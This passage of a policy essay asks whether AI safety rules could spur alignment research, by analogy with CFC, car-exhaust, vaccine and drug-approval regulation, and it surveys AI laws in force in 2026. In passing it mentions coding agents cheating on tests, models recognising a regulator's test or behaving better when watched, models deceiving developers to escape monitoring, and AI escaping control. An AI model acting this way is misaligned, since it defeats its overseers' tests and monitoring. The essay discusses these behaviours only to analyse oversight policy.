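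Patents also rose sharply for almost all of the six substitutes that Dugoua identified as having only industrial uses, such as large chillers and precision cleaning. Consumers would never notice the change in those uses, so public alarm about the ozone hole seems unlikely to explain the whole rise.

Dialogue Earth is right that DuPont had found the molecule, but much of the work of making it usable came later, as Dugoua says. Chemists had known the possible substitutes for decades, at least on paper, and knew that a good one would resemble a CFC with fewer chlorine atoms. Replacing one of the two chlorine atoms in CFC-12 with hydrogen gives HCFC-22, and replacing both gives HFC-32. But companies lacked a cheap way to make most of the candidates in bulk, evidence about their toxicity, and equipment that worked with them. Patents mentioning HFC-134a rose from about one a year before the treaty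 to about 30 a year soon after it.

The Montreal Protocol is therefore good evidence that a rule can get companies to develop a known idea, but much weaker evidence that a rule can lead to a new one.

The treaty also began with a target that industry thought it could meet. Diplomats failed to get a full ban in 1987, and companies could make many of the early cuts by recycling CFCs or wasting less. Governments agreed to a complete phase-out in the 1990 and 1992 amendments, after research had lowered the expected cost. Dugoua sees this as a ratchet, in which a modest but binding target leads to research that makes a stricter target affordable. CFC production and consumption fell by more than 80% within a decade.

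### How much research a price change buys

Dugoua also estimates how strongly research responded to the cost of continuing to use CFCs. An earlier study had forecast that holding production at its 1980 level would raise CFC prices by 500% to 1,000%. Dividing the 135% rise in patents by those percentages gives an elasticity of 0.14 to 0.27.

Two studies of energy prices offer a comparison. Popp (2002), in *Induced Innovation and Energy Prices*, used US patents from 1970 to 1994 to measure how inventors responded to energy prices. Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016), in *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, followed 3,412 firms and individual patent holders in car technology from 1986 to 2005. They compared firms that faced different fuel prices because they sold in different countries.

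| Study | What became more expensive | Research measured | Elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dugoua | CFCs | Patents on substitutes | 0.14 to 0.27 |
| Popp | Energy | Energy patents, short run | 0.06 |
| Popp | Energy | Energy patents, long run | 0.35 |
| Aghion and colleagues | Car fuel | Electric, hybrid and hydrogen car patents | 0.84 to 0.97 |
| Aghion and colleagues | Car fuel | Combustion-engine patents | −0.55 to −0.57 |

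Dugoua's range looks lower partly because the energy studies use logarithms, which give different answers when changes are this large. With logarithms, a 135% rise in patents after a price increase of 500% to 1,000% is an elasticity of 0.36 to 0.48, and Dugoua's higher estimate of a 400% rise in patents gives 0.67 to 0.90. The response to the Montreal Protocol was therefore roughly in line with the response to energy prices.

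If these elasticities applied to alignment, which nobody has tested, doubling the return to alignment work would eventually increase the amount done by 28% to 96%. That would be a large response, but much smaller than in the model where every scientist switches at once.

The response also takes time to build. Popp's estimates imply that about 17% of the long-run effect occurs in the first year and about 60% within five years. Some fields responded much faster. *Lessons From Patents* (Popp, 2003) reports that inventors filed 10 US solar energy patents in 1972 and 218 in 1975, after the first oil crisis. But patenting in most energy technologies peaked in the late 1970s, while energy prices kept rising until 1981. Popp attributes this to diminishing returns, since later patents were less likely to be useful to other inventors. A permanent incentive may therefore produce only a temporary surge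 in research if researchers run out of promising ideas.

Aghion and colleagues' results also support the theory of path dependence. A firm with 10% more past combustion-engine patents filed about 5.5% more new ones, but only about 1.4% more clean-car patents. Public research subsidies, which theorists recommend alongside a carbon tax, had no detectable effect on clean-car patents. They were associated with more patents on fuel-efficient combustion engines, probably because most of the money was for energy efficiency. A subsidy for "AI safety" could similarly go mostly to improvements that companies were already making.

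Patent counts measure effort better than progress, so they can favour the worse of two policies, as the regulation of American coal power shows. Before 1990, most new coal plants had to install scrubbers that removed 90% of the sulphur dioxide from their smoke. Inventors filed many patents, but Popp finds that these only made scrubbers cheaper to run. Plants had no reason to remove more than 90%. A 1990 law then introduced tradable pollution permits, so a plant that cut its pollution further could sell the permits it no longer needed. Inventors filed fewer scrubber patents, but the scrubbers improved, and in 1995 power companies installed 11 that removed at least 95%.

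### Car exhaust and electric cars

The US Clean Air Act of 1970 required a 90% cut in hydrocarbons and carbon monoxide from new cars by 1975, and a similar cut in nitrogen oxides by 1976. The timeline *Milestones* gives the limits as 0.41 grams of hydrocarbons, 3.4 grams of carbon monoxide and 0.4 grams of nitrogen oxides per mile. According to MECA's *Regulatory Background on the U.S. Mobile Source Emission Control Program*, lawmakers knew the technology to meet the standards did not exist and wanted to force its development. EBSCO's *Automakers Introduce the Catalytic Converter* reports that carmakers called the standards technically impossible.

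The carmakers were right about the deadlines. General Motors, Ford, Chrysler and others asked the Environmental Protection Agency for more time (*Decision of the Administrator on Remand*, 1973). The agency refused, but gave them another year after a federal court told it to reconsider. More postponements followed as fuel prices rose and the economy weakened. An article in the 1975 Congressional Record describes officials weighing public health against fuel economy, car prices and the survival of an industry that contributed 16% of the gross national product. Congress finally moved the deadlines to 1980 and 1981 and loosened the nitrogen oxide limit to 1 gram per mile.

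The carmakers were wrong about the technology. Even the looser interim limits led them to fit catalytic converters to most new American cars from the 1975 model year. In a converter, exhaust flows over a surface coated with metals such as platinum, which help carbon monoxide and unburnt fuel react with oxygen to form carbon dioxide and water. Nitrogen oxides were harder to remove because that means taking oxygen away from them. One converter could do both jobs only if sensors and a computer kept air and fuel almost exactly balanced, and such systems became common around 1981. Today's cars are 99% cleaner than those of 1970, according to Resilience's *How California's war on smog...* (2026).

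The French engineer Eugene Houdry had developed catalytic converters in the 1950s. John German, a former Environmental Protection Agency official, told the motoring publisher Hagerty that the government had mandated technology "that nobody knew how to do at the time", which is true of a converter that could last for years in an ordinary car. One of the main obstacles was that the lead in petrol ruined converters, and regulators could help by requiring filling stations to sell unleaded petrol. As with CFCs, the exhaust rule gave companies a reason to finish what inventors had begun.

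California tried to force a bigger change in 1990. Its air regulator required the largest carmakers to make exhaust-free cars 2% of their sales in the state from 1998, 5% from 2001 and 10% from 2003. In practice this meant battery-electric cars. General Motors leased about 1,100 of its electric EV1s, the first version of which typically travelled less than 100 miles on a charge. In 1996, after an expert panel concluded that better batteries would not be ready in time, the regulator dropped the quotas for 1998 to 2002. It later let carmakers meet much of the remaining requirement with hybrids and very clean petrol cars.

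The mandate may still have redirected research. Aghion and colleagues found few clean-car patents worldwide before 1992. After 1995 the number grew by an average of 23% a year, peaking at 724 in 2002. Fuel prices and competition between carmakers could also explain this growth, and nobody can observe the same years without the mandate. Whatever the cause, several years of extra research did not produce an affordable long-range electric car by the deadline. The lithium-ion batteries that eventually made such a car possible were developed in large part because laptop and phone makers wanted them.

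Later standards had more success. Rozendaal and Vollebergh (2021), in *Policy-Induced Innovation in Clean Technologies*, studied car patents from 2000 to 2016, when the European Union and the United States announced much stricter limits on fuel use and carbon dioxide. They measured a standard's strictness by how far the average carmaker still had to improve to meet it, and found that stricter standards led to more clean patents, especially for electric and hydrogen cars. Earlier studies had found no robust effect from fuel-economy standards, perhaps because carmakers could meet them with existing technology and so had little reason to look for anything radical.

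Rozendaal and Vollebergh found no evidence that the standards reduced research on combustion engines. If AI companies responded in the same way, a safety rule would add alignment research without slowing capabilities research. That would suit people who want safer products soon, but not those who hope regulation will also slow AI development.

### Which stage of vaccine research responded

Finkelstein (2004), in *Static and Dynamic Effects of Health Policy*, looked separately at early and late research, which patent counts tend to mix together. Three US policies meant to get more people vaccinated with existing vaccines had also raised what companies could expect to earn from new ones.

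- In 1986 Congress created a fund to compensate people injured by vaccines against polio, diphtheria-tetanus, measles-mumps-rubella and pertussis. It protected manufacturers from lawsuits.
- In 1991 the Centers for Disease Control recommended hepatitis B vaccination for every infant, which turned a small market of high-risk adults into one of about four million births a year.
- In 1993 Medicare, the public insurance programme for older Americans, began to cover flu vaccination in full.

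Finkelstein compared vaccines for these six diseases with vaccines for 26 others. Diphtheria and tetanus count as one disease, as do measles, mumps and rubella, because manufacturers usually combine the vaccines. Before the policies, companies started about 0.5 clinical trials a year for each affected disease. The policies added about 1.2 trials a year per disease, which Finkelstein describes as a 2.5-fold increase. The increase began about a year after the policies and lasted to the end of the data in 1999. Each extra dollar of expected annual revenue led companies to spend about 6 cents more a year on development.

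Finkelstein found no statistically significant change in earlier-stage research, measured by animal trials and patent applications, even when allowing for delays of up to ten years. This finding is less certain than the increase in clinical trials, because the data on animal trials are patchy and researchers patent relatively few vaccine discoveries. But the speed of the response in clinical trials also suggests that companies were using ideas they already had. Established vaccine makers accounted for almost all the extra trials in the first three years, and people in the industry told Finkelstein that companies routinely shelved vaccines that worked in animals but would not make enough money.

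Even late-stage work took years to reach patients. The number of newly approved vaccines did not change in the first six years after a policy, then rose by 0.3 to 0.4 a year for each disease.

The value of the extra research depended on how much room there was for improvement. Existing hepatitis B vaccines were already about 95% effective, so new trials mostly helped companies take sales from one another. The best flu vaccine was only 58% effective, while experts thought 85% was feasible. Finkelstein estimated that a nasal spray approved in 2003 would bring benefits of $4.3 billion a year if regulators later approved it for the elderly. But they restricted it to people under 50, so most of the Medicare patients whose coverage had created the incentive could not use it.

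### What alignment has in common with these cases

Frontier developers are most like the successful industries in their skills. They employ people who know how to train and study advanced models, much as DuPont employed chemists who understood CFCs. The firms with the most CFC patents also tended to file the most patents on substitutes. But 87% of the 566 firms that patented CFC substitutes after 1987 had never done so before, and these newcomers supplied 43% of the patents. Chemical companies could make or buy the molecules they wanted to study, whereas alignment researchers outside the frontier developers may need access to models those developers control. A safety rule would therefore probably attract more newcomers if it also guaranteed that access.

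A credible penalty is harder to arrange. The Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions kept countries from staying out of the treaty and taking over the CFC business. The Clean Air Act allowed fines of up to $10,000 for each illegal car, enough to close a carmaker, but the government was unwilling to shut down so large an industry. A government that relies on AI companies for economic growth, or for an advantage over a rival country, would face similar pressure. Postponing a rule could also do more damage in AI than it did with cars. Each extra year of dirty exhaust harmed people's health, but regulators could still tighten the rule later. They might not get that chance if a company released an AI system that could escape human control.

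Alignment also lacks a single measurable target. Inspectors could weigh CFC shipments and measure the grams of pollutant a car emitted per mile, although some carmakers later cheated on the tests. Nobody has a comparable measurement for whether a model will behave well when it believes no one is watching. An AI regulator could measure something narrower, such as how often a coding agent hard-codes the answer to a test, and cap the rate. Companies would probably meet the cap, but the experience with scrubbers suggests that they might then stop improving, and some might train models to recognise the regulator's test.

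The biggest doubt is whether researchers know what to develop. Some alignment methods are roughly where the CFC substitutes were in 1987, or where the shelved vaccines were. Researchers can already monitor models, inspect some of their internal activity and repair faulty training tasks, and a strict rule could plausibly get companies to use and improve these methods within a few years. Controlling a model much more capable than its overseers may be more like California's battery problem, where the goal was clear but the technology was not ready. It could be even harder, because a company might not notice a failed alignment method the way drivers noticed an empty battery.

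AI developers would also have to align models that keep changing. A new coolant had to work in much the same refrigerators in 1992 as in 1987, so governments could tighten the Montreal Protocol over those five years while chemists developed coolants that met it. AI models change far more in five years, and a method that aligns one generation may fail on the next. If Kokotajlo's median forecast is right and AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2028, a safety law passed now would have about two years to work. The Montreal Protocol took that long to produce a detectable rise in patents, and the vaccine policies took seven years or more to produce new vaccines.

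## What drug approval suggests about licensing AI

Inspectors could check CFC quotas and exhaust limits with a measurement. To get the kind of licence Tegmark wants, AI companies would have to do something closer to what drug companies must do, which is persuade independent experts, through long and expensive experiments, that a complicated product is safe. In the United States, the experts who review drugs work for the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Economists have argued for half a century about how its rules affect research.

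### What the 1962 amendments required

From 1938, American companies had to satisfy the FDA that a new drug was safe, but they could start selling it if the agency raised no objection within sixty days. Then thalidomide, a sedative that pregnant women took for nausea, caused severe birth defects, mostly in Europe. Congress responded in 1962 with the Kefauver-Harris amendments, whose main changes Grabowski, Vernon and Thomas describe in *Estimating the Effects of Regulation on Innovation*. Companies now had to prove that a drug was effective, in addition to proving it was safe. They had to submit animal results and a testing plan before giving it to people, and they needed the FDA's explicit approval before selling it. The FDA also gained control over advertising claims. The average review took seven months in 1962 and 27 months after 1967.

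Approval now follows a sequence of trials. In Phase I, researchers usually give the drug to healthy volunteers to look for toxic effects. In Phases II and III, they give it to patients to learn whether it works and what harm it does. The company then sends all its data to the FDA, which decides whether the company may sell the drug. The FDA can also order further studies after approval, but it has trouble enforcing these orders. Companies promised 85 such studies for drugs approved in 2008 and had completed 26 of them five years later.

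Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, argue that the strength of drug approval comes from combining compulsory tests with a veto. The regulator usually wants more evidence than the company would have gathered otherwise, so the company tests more. Drug companies also make most of their money from their newest products, so they will soon need the FDA's approval again, which gives them a reason to behave well. The same would be true of AI developers, who depend even more on their latest models.

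### Why fewer drugs appeared after 1962

The economist Sam Peltzman published the best-known criticism of the amendments, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, in 1973. From 1951 to 1962, companies introduced an average of 42 drugs a year based on compounds that nobody had sold before. From 1963 to 1970 the average was 16, a fall of about 60%. Peltzman used data from before the amendments to estimate how the supply of new drugs followed demand, measured by such things as the number of prescriptions. The estimates implied that demand explained none of the fall, and he attributed all of it to the amendments.

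That conclusion assumes that nothing else changed on the supply side. Critics offered several other explanations.

One objection was that many of the missing drugs were ineffective, so patients had lost little. Peltzman had checked this against the judgements of hospitals, state welfare agencies' expert panels and the American Medical Association. Their judgements suggested that fewer than 10% of new drugs were ineffective, both before and after 1962. If so, ineffective drugs can account for at most about four of the 26 that went missing each year.

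Another argument was that the decline had started before the law, which is partly right. The number of new chemical entities held steady until 1962, but new combinations and versions of existing drugs had already fallen from about 350 a year in the mid-1950s to about 240. Grabowski and colleagues also estimate, without much precision, that the number of new drugs per dollar of research was falling by about 10% a year in the 1950s. Companies may have used up the easier discoveries.

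The FDA pointed out that other countries were also introducing fewer drugs. Grabowski and colleagues tested this by comparing the United States with Britain. Thalidomide had frightened British doctors and companies at least as much, and they had access to the same science. But Britain did not require formal proof that a drug worked until 1971.

| Period | US discoveries per $1 million of research | UK discoveries per $1 million of research |
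|---|---|---|
| 1960–61 | 0.232 | 0.408 |
| 1962–66 | 0.054 | 0.232 |
| 1966–70 | 0.039 | 0.144 |
| 1970–74 | 0.029 | 0.061 |

Between 1960–61 and 1966–70, research productivity fell by a factor of about 5.9 in the United States and 2.8 in Britain. If American productivity would otherwise have fallen by the same factor as Britain's, the amendments made each new American drug about 2.1 times as expensive to develop (5.9 ÷ 2.8). Grabowski and colleagues' statistical estimates of this multiple range from 1.8 to 2.3. After Britain tightened its own rules, British productivity fell by more than half, while American productivity fell by a quarter.

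The comparison has only two years of British data from before 1962. But Britain introduced safety reviews in 1963, and British companies also developed drugs for the American market, so regulation probably caused some of the British fall too, which would make its true effect larger than the comparison suggests. Peltzman was probably right that the law reduced the number of new drugs, but wrong to blame it for the whole decline.

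Companies' research spending rose severalfold over the same period. Under a strict approval rule, then, spending can rise sharply while the number of inventions falls, partly because the tests cost so much. An AI licence might likewise produce large safety departments that mostly prepare evidence for the regulator.

But the number of new drugs is more comparable to the number of new AI models than to progress in alignment, and Tegmark would happily accept fewer models. The 1962 law required companies to find out whether their drugs worked, and they started to do so. They could because pharmacologists, statisticians and cancer researchers were developing the methods of the modern clinical trial around the same time. Alignment researchers don't yet have an equivalent method to offer a regulator.

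### How approval can create a market

Approval can also encourage invention. In 2010, Harvard political scientist Daniel Carpenter and his coauthors Grimmer and Lomazoff argued that buyers will try new products more readily if they trust a regulator to keep bad ones off the market. Suppose half of all new drugs are worth $100 to a patient, half are worth nothing, and nobody can tell them apart. Patients will pay at most $50 for a new drug, so if a good one costs $70 to develop and supply, nobody will make it. Once a credible agency screens out the useless half, patients will pay up to $100 and the good drug becomes profitable.

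Evidence from medical devices, such as pacemakers and artificial hips, gives this argument some support. Europe has traditionally required less testing than the United States. *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality* compares the two and finds signs that what buyers learned from the stricter American tests was worth the delay and expense. In its model, American policy was about as strict as it should have been, and Europe would have gained from more testing.

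Rogers found in *Regulating the Innovators* that relaxing American rules for some medical devices led to more and better inventions, especially from small and inexperienced companies. Severe injuries did not rise, and for mature technologies they declined. The two findings are compatible if approval is most useful while a technology is unfamiliar and lawsuits and technical standards can take over later. Rogers's result is a weak argument against licensing the most capable models, because misalignment is still unfamiliar and lawsuits are not much use after a catastrophe.

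Certification would do less to create a market for alignment, though. Patients avoid drugs they doubt, but companies already buy AI systems whose alignment nobody can guarantee, because they can see the work those systems do. A certificate would mainly increase sales to cautious buyers, such as a hospital or power company that won't give an AI agent control of anything important. Those sales could be worth a lot, but only if the buyers trust the certificate.

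### Why cancer research favours quick results

Approval rules can also influence which problems researchers choose. *Do Firms Underinvest in Long-Term Research?* (Budish, Roin and Williams, 2015) studied this in cancer, where companies usually have to show that a drug helps patients live longer. A trial can show this quickly if most patients die within a year or two, but it takes much longer if most live for many years.

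Two prostate cancer studies published in 2011 illustrate the difference. One tested a treatment for cancer that had spread to other parts of the body. Researchers followed the patients for about a year, and the trial took three years. The other tested a treatment for cancer that had not spread. Researchers followed those patients for about nine years, and the trial took 18 years. A biotechnology company paid for the short trial, and the US government paid for the long one.

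Patents help to explain why. An American patent lasts 20 years from filing, and companies generally file when they discover a drug. If a company filed on the day its trial began, a three-year trial would leave 17 years of protected sales and an 18-year trial would leave two. Managers who care too much about the near future would make the bias worse. Budish and colleagues could not tell how much each cause contributed.

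Researchers divided cancer patients into 201 groups by type of cancer and how far it had spread, then counted the trials open to each group from 1973 to 2011. Groups with a five-year survival rate 10 percentage points higher had 8.7% fewer trials on average. Nearly 12,000 trials were for cancers that had spread widely, about 6,000 were for cancers that had not spread, and only about 500 were on preventing cancer.

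Perhaps treatments for early cancers are harder to improve, or patients want new ones less. Budish and colleagues tested these explanations using the blood cancers, leukaemias and lymphomas. The FDA has long allowed trials for these cancers to use a surrogate endpoint, an early sign that stands in for survival. Doctors count blood cells and examine bone marrow to see whether the disease has retreated, so a trial can be short even if patients live for years.

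Blood cancers had about twice as many trials as other cancers with similar survival rates, and among blood cancers, better survival did not go with fewer trials. Where patients died quickly, so that a surrogate endpoint saved little time, blood cancers had no more trials than other cancers. Blood cancers are therefore unlikely to have attracted research just because the science was easier.

Even a government that cared only about patients would prefer faster projects, other things being equal, so Budish and colleagues compared public and private trials. When the survival rate was 10 percentage points higher, there were 8.6% fewer public trials and 13% fewer private ones. Nearly all the trials that lasted more than 20 years had public funding, as did the trials behind two of the six drugs that the FDA had approved for preventing cancer. The other four drugs relied on surrogate endpoints.

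Budish and colleagues estimate that if trials for other cancers had been as quick as those for blood cancers, Americans diagnosed with cancer in 2003 would have lived about 890,000 more years in total. They value those years at $89 billion, with an uncertainty range of $7 billion to $172 billion.

An AI licence could create a similar bias. Patents matter less in AI, but a model may lose its lead to a competitor within months, so waiting for approval is even more expensive. If a model earns most of its money in its first year, a company that needs a month to demonstrate its alignment method loses a twelfth of that year, while one that needs twelve months loses all of it. Companies would prefer to work on faults they can count quickly, such as a coding agent cheating on its tests. They would have less reason to study whether a training method will still work on models several generations later.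 That research may matter most for superintelligence, and governments might have to pay for it, as they did for the longest cancer trials.

A regulator could reduce the bias by accepting early signs of alignment, provided the signs were reliable. In leukaemia, blood counts are a good surrogate for survival because they track it closely. Prostate-specific antigen is a more doubtful surrogate. Its level in the blood rises with prostate cancer but does not drive the disease, so a drug might lower it without helping the patient.

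Good surrogates can take decades to find. The Framingham Heart Study, which the US government funded, followed people for many years and identified high blood pressure and high cholesterol as major causes of heart disease. Companies could then win approval for heart drugs by showing that the drugs lowered either. No company had much reason to pay for a discovery that its competitors could use too, and the same is true of a test for alignment.

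### Why the first device of its kind waits longer

Companies wait longer for approval when their evidence is of an unfamiliar kind. *Innovation under regulatory uncertainty* (Stern, 2017) found that the first high-risk medical device of a new kind spent 7.2 months, or 34%, longer in FDA review than the next one. The delay added at least 7% to the cost of bringing a device to market. Pioneering drugs don't face this delay. An earlier version of the research, in *Essays in the Economics of Health Care* (Stern, 2014), cites a study in which the first drug in a market got through review slightly faster than the second.

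Stern found that technical novelty made little difference to the delay, which suggests that it was not mainly due to regulators needing time to understand a new technology. The FDA had been approving implantable defibrillators, which correct dangerous heart rhythms with electrical pulses, since the 1980s. When manufacturers changed the design enough for the agency to create a new category, the first device in that category waited longer, even though the agency already knew how defibrillators worked. Reviews became faster once the FDA published objective guidelines for what an application should contain.

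Such guidelines can take years. In 2002, companies first asked the FDA to approve drug-coated stents, tiny tubes that hold arteries open. According to MedWrench's *Two eminent reasons to speed device approvals*, the agency published its criteria in 2008, after clearing four of the stents.

Tegmark expects the first company to meet an AI safety standard to earn a fortune. Stern's results suggest that it would also have to help the regulator work out what counts as proof, and that its competitors would then be approved faster. A company with a new way to demonstrate alignment might prefer to let a competitor go first, or to submit weaker but familiar evidence. Small companies were less likely to pioneer new medical devices, probably because they were least able to withstand the delay. Small AI labs could avoid some of the delay by selling their methods to a frontier developer, but the developer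 would still have to be willing to go first.

### Where AI differs from drugs

A drug company sells the same molecule it tested, but AI developers revise their models every few months, and customers can retrain a model or connect it to new tools in ways that change what it can do. *Characteristics of Pivotal Trials and FDA Review of Innovative Devices* (Rising and Moscovitch, 2015) found that the main trials of 27 innovative medical devices lasted a median of three years. An AI model would be obsolete by the end of a trial that long. If the regulator required a new review after every change, developers would delay fixing faults, but without that requirement they could sell a changed model that nobody had tested.

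One way around this is to license the developer's methods as well as its models. In the debate that The Cognitive Revolution published, Ball noted that aviation rules cover how information flows through a manufacturer and who is responsible for risk, as well as the parts it makes. Such rules would still apply after a model update, but a company can have an excellent risk department without knowing how to align a superintelligence.

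Drug trials also benefit from a century of experience with what goes wrong. Researchers know how to look for liver damage and can count the patients who have it. Carpenter and Ezell consider the lack of comparable indicators for catastrophic AI risk one of the two greatest obstacles to an FDA for AI. A trial with thousands of patients can measure a side effect that affects one in a few hundred, but no trial can measure the frequency of an AI takeover, so the regulator would have to infer the danger from milder misbehaviour. An AI model may also behave better when it recognises a test, whereas a drug affects a patient's liver the same way inside and outside a trial.

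Carpenter and Ezell see enforcement as the other great obstacle. A drug that fails its trials is harmless on the shelf, but somebody could steal an unreleased AI model, or the model could do damage during testing, as OpenAI's agents did at Hugging Face. Approval before sale would come too late to prevent that, so a licence might have to cover training too. The most capable models need enormous data centres, which makes their training hard to hide, but developers could move to countries with weaker rules. Those countries might later tighten their rules, however. European drug regulation was once laxer than American regulation and later became stricter, by many accounts.

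None of this makes approval impossible, and Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could begin with lighter rules, such as compulsory reporting, and learn from them. American drug regulation developed that way. A 1906 law let the government remove dangerous drugs from sale, the 1938 law required companies to prove a drug was safe before selling it, and the 1962 amendments required them to prove it worked too. This process took 56 years, and Congress passed the later laws only after public disasters.

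## What AI safety rules require and how companies respond

No government yet requires AI companies to prove that a model is aligned before they sell it. The rules in force in December 2026 mostly require companies to test their models, describe how they handle risk and report what goes wrong. Whether such rules lead to alignment research depends on what a company has to deliver. A company can document a badly aligned model, test it, or add a safeguard such as a filter that blocks questions about nerve gas, all without improving the model's alignment. It needs better alignment only if the regulator demands a result, such as a model that doesn't deceive its operators.

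### Europe, California and New York

The European Union's AI Act is the most demanding of the written laws. Its toughest duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". According to Steptoe's *EU AI Act obligations for GPAI models now applicable*, the Act presumes this risk if a developer used more than 10²⁵ computing operations to train the model. *Article 55* requires developers to evaluate these models, partly by attacking them to find weaknesses. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* lists duties to assess and reduce risks and to report incidents. Developers must also protect the models from theft.

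Companies have a lot of say in what reducing risk means. The EU AI Act lets them comply by following an approved code of practice or a European standard, or by persuading the Commission that another method is adequate. The code lists loss of control as one of four risks to examine, along with weapons, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Companies that sign it promise to release a model only if they find its risks acceptable, and they write the criteria for that themselves. Either a better-aligned model or looser criteria would make the loss-of-control assessment easier to pass.

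The duties began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Since then it has been able to evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). But the unit that evaluates models had only 36 staff (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Brando Benifei, who steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of the Hugging Face break-in from a company's blog post (Gao, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*).

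The Commission sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, with extra questions for developers of models with systemic risk, according to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic how many safety incidents they had experienced and what they had changed as a result. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor.

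That last question is the nearest any regulator has come to creating demand for alignment research. The Commission has only asked so far, but if it required developers to be able to monitor their models' reasoning, a company with an efficient model whose reasoning was unreadable would have to find a way to read it or lose European customers. Uuk also summarises an open letter which complains that the Act's most demanding duties rely on what companies declare about themselves, and urges the EU to build the capacity to check. The newsletter comes from the Future of Life Institute, Tegmark's organisation, which wants strict enforcement, but 36 people would struggle to check every developer's claims.

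California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires less. Large developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about serious incidents. Some of these requirements concern alignment. The plan must cover the risk that a model used inside the company gets around its overseers, and a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring can count as an incident. A company with better-aligned models would probably have fewer such incidents to report. But a company breaks the law only if it fails to publish, report or follow its own plan, and the fine is at most $1 million per violation.

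New York nearly adopted stricter rules than California's SB 53. In *The RAISE Act can stop the AI industry's race to the bottom*, Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state legislature, describes the version that passed in June 2025. It would have required companies that spend over $100 million training the most capable models to publish and follow a safety plan, disclose incidents, and withhold any model that their own tests showed would pose an unreasonable risk of catastrophe. The governor signed the bill that December after agreeing on amendments that removed the ban on releasing such models and brought it close to SB 53. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

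The ban would have made safety a condition of sale, as Tegmark wants, but it would also have given companies a reason not to test their models very hard, because their own results could have forced them to withhold one. Independent testers would avoid that problem, but they would need funding and access to the models.

Both state laws also face federal opposition. In late 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws, and Jenner & Block's *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws* describes California's as a likely target. An executive order can't repeal a state law, but it can make companies doubt that the law will last. A company has little reason to start a five-year research programme for a rule that may be gone in two years.

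| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What a company must provide | Does better alignment help it comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Enforceable since August 2026 | Documents, tests and safeguards | Yes, but the company can set its own bar |
| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Documents and incident reports | Slightly, because there are fewer incidents to report |
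| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Documents and incident reports | Slightly, for the same reason |
| US federal review | In operation, with secret criteria | Early access and, in practice, government consent | Unknown, since the known cases were mainly about hacking |

### Federal approval without a published standard

On paper, federal policy is the weakest of the four. Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that would give the government access to the most capable models up to 30 days before release (Conner 2026, *The Many Open Questions*, Lawfare). The order also rules out compulsory licensing. The legal journal Just Security pointed out that Trump could not lawfully have created a licence anyway without an existing statute or a new law from Congress.

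Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable and Mythos. The Brennan Center (2026) described the move as a chaotic ban on foreigners using Fable. Anthropic withdrew both models from the public and restored them on 1 July. OpenAI had planned an open launch of GPT-5.6, but on 26 June, at the government's request, it released the model only to a small group of partners it had identified to officials. OpenAI said it did not want this to become "the long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026). On 8 July the administration allowed the full launch.

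Commentators with different politics call this a licensing system. The left-leaning Center for American Progress does so in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, and the Foundation for American Innovation, which is friendlier to the technology industry, says much the same in *What Should Be Done* (2026). Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* calls it "the worst version" of a licence because officials acted after the release and without clear rules, and suggests they may have been punishing Anthropic for an earlier quarrel.

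The administration completed its framework in August but has not published it. Conner was still asking in October which models it covers and who may see it.

The government can now keep a frontier model off the market, which is half of what Tegmark asks for. The missing half is a standard that companies can see. A licence creates demand for alignment research only if companies know that better alignment would win approval. Without a visible standard, a company can't tell whether another $100 million of research would get its model released any sooner, and it might reasonably spend the money on hiring people who know the officials instead.

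The government's known reason for intervening was that Mythos was so good at finding ways into computer systems. This also had little to do with alignment, because a model that does exactly what its user wants is still dangerous if the user wants to hack a bank. The obvious remedy is to control who can use the model, and the government did that.

### The cheapest way to comply

A company can respond to a safety rule in many ways, and alignment research is rarely the cheapest. Companies don't publish what each response costs, so any attempt at ranking them by cost is rough.

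Paperwork is the cheapest way for a company to respond to a safety rule. A few lawyers and researchers can write a safety plan for a model that took hundreds of millions of dollars to train. More testing requires skilled people and a lot of computing power. It can lead to alignment research if the tests find a fault, but testing alone doesn't fix the fault. Lobbying also costs little compared with a training run, and a company that gets a rule weakened saves money on every later model.

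Misuse filters are usually separate models, called classifiers, that read the questions and answers and block dangerous ones. They cost more, need constant maintenance, and annoy customers whose harmless questions they block by mistake. But companies know how to build them and can improve them without learning anything about why the main model behaves as it does. Filters can still delay a product. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reports that Anthropic has stopped general releases of new frontier models while its protections catch up.

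Delaying or restricting a release reduces sales. GPT-5.6's general release was delayed by twelve days, which a large company can survive, but a developer could lose its lead if the delay lasted several months. Relocating is expensive and often doesn't help, because the European rules cover foreign companies that sell to Europeans. To escape them, a company would also have to give up its European customers. Bores points out that Wall Street didn't move to Delaware when New York introduced cybersecurity rules for financial companies in 2017. But according to Bores, those rules mostly required what responsible companies already did, so moving would have saved them little.

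Alignment research is the hardest response to price because it may not work. Suppose it costs R and has a chance p of satisfying the regulator, and that a company which fails will lose sales worth L. If nothing cheaper would satisfy the regulator, research is worth paying for when

p × L > R.

If a restricted release would cost the company $1.2 billion in sales and the research would cost $200 million, the research needs at least a one-in-six chance of success to be worth funding. If half the sales would be lost before the research succeeded, it needs a one-in-three chance. A method that works on five models in a row spreads its cost over all of them, so the required chance falls to about one in thirty. Filters and reports need new work for each model, so a company that expects a rule to last has more reason to invest in research.

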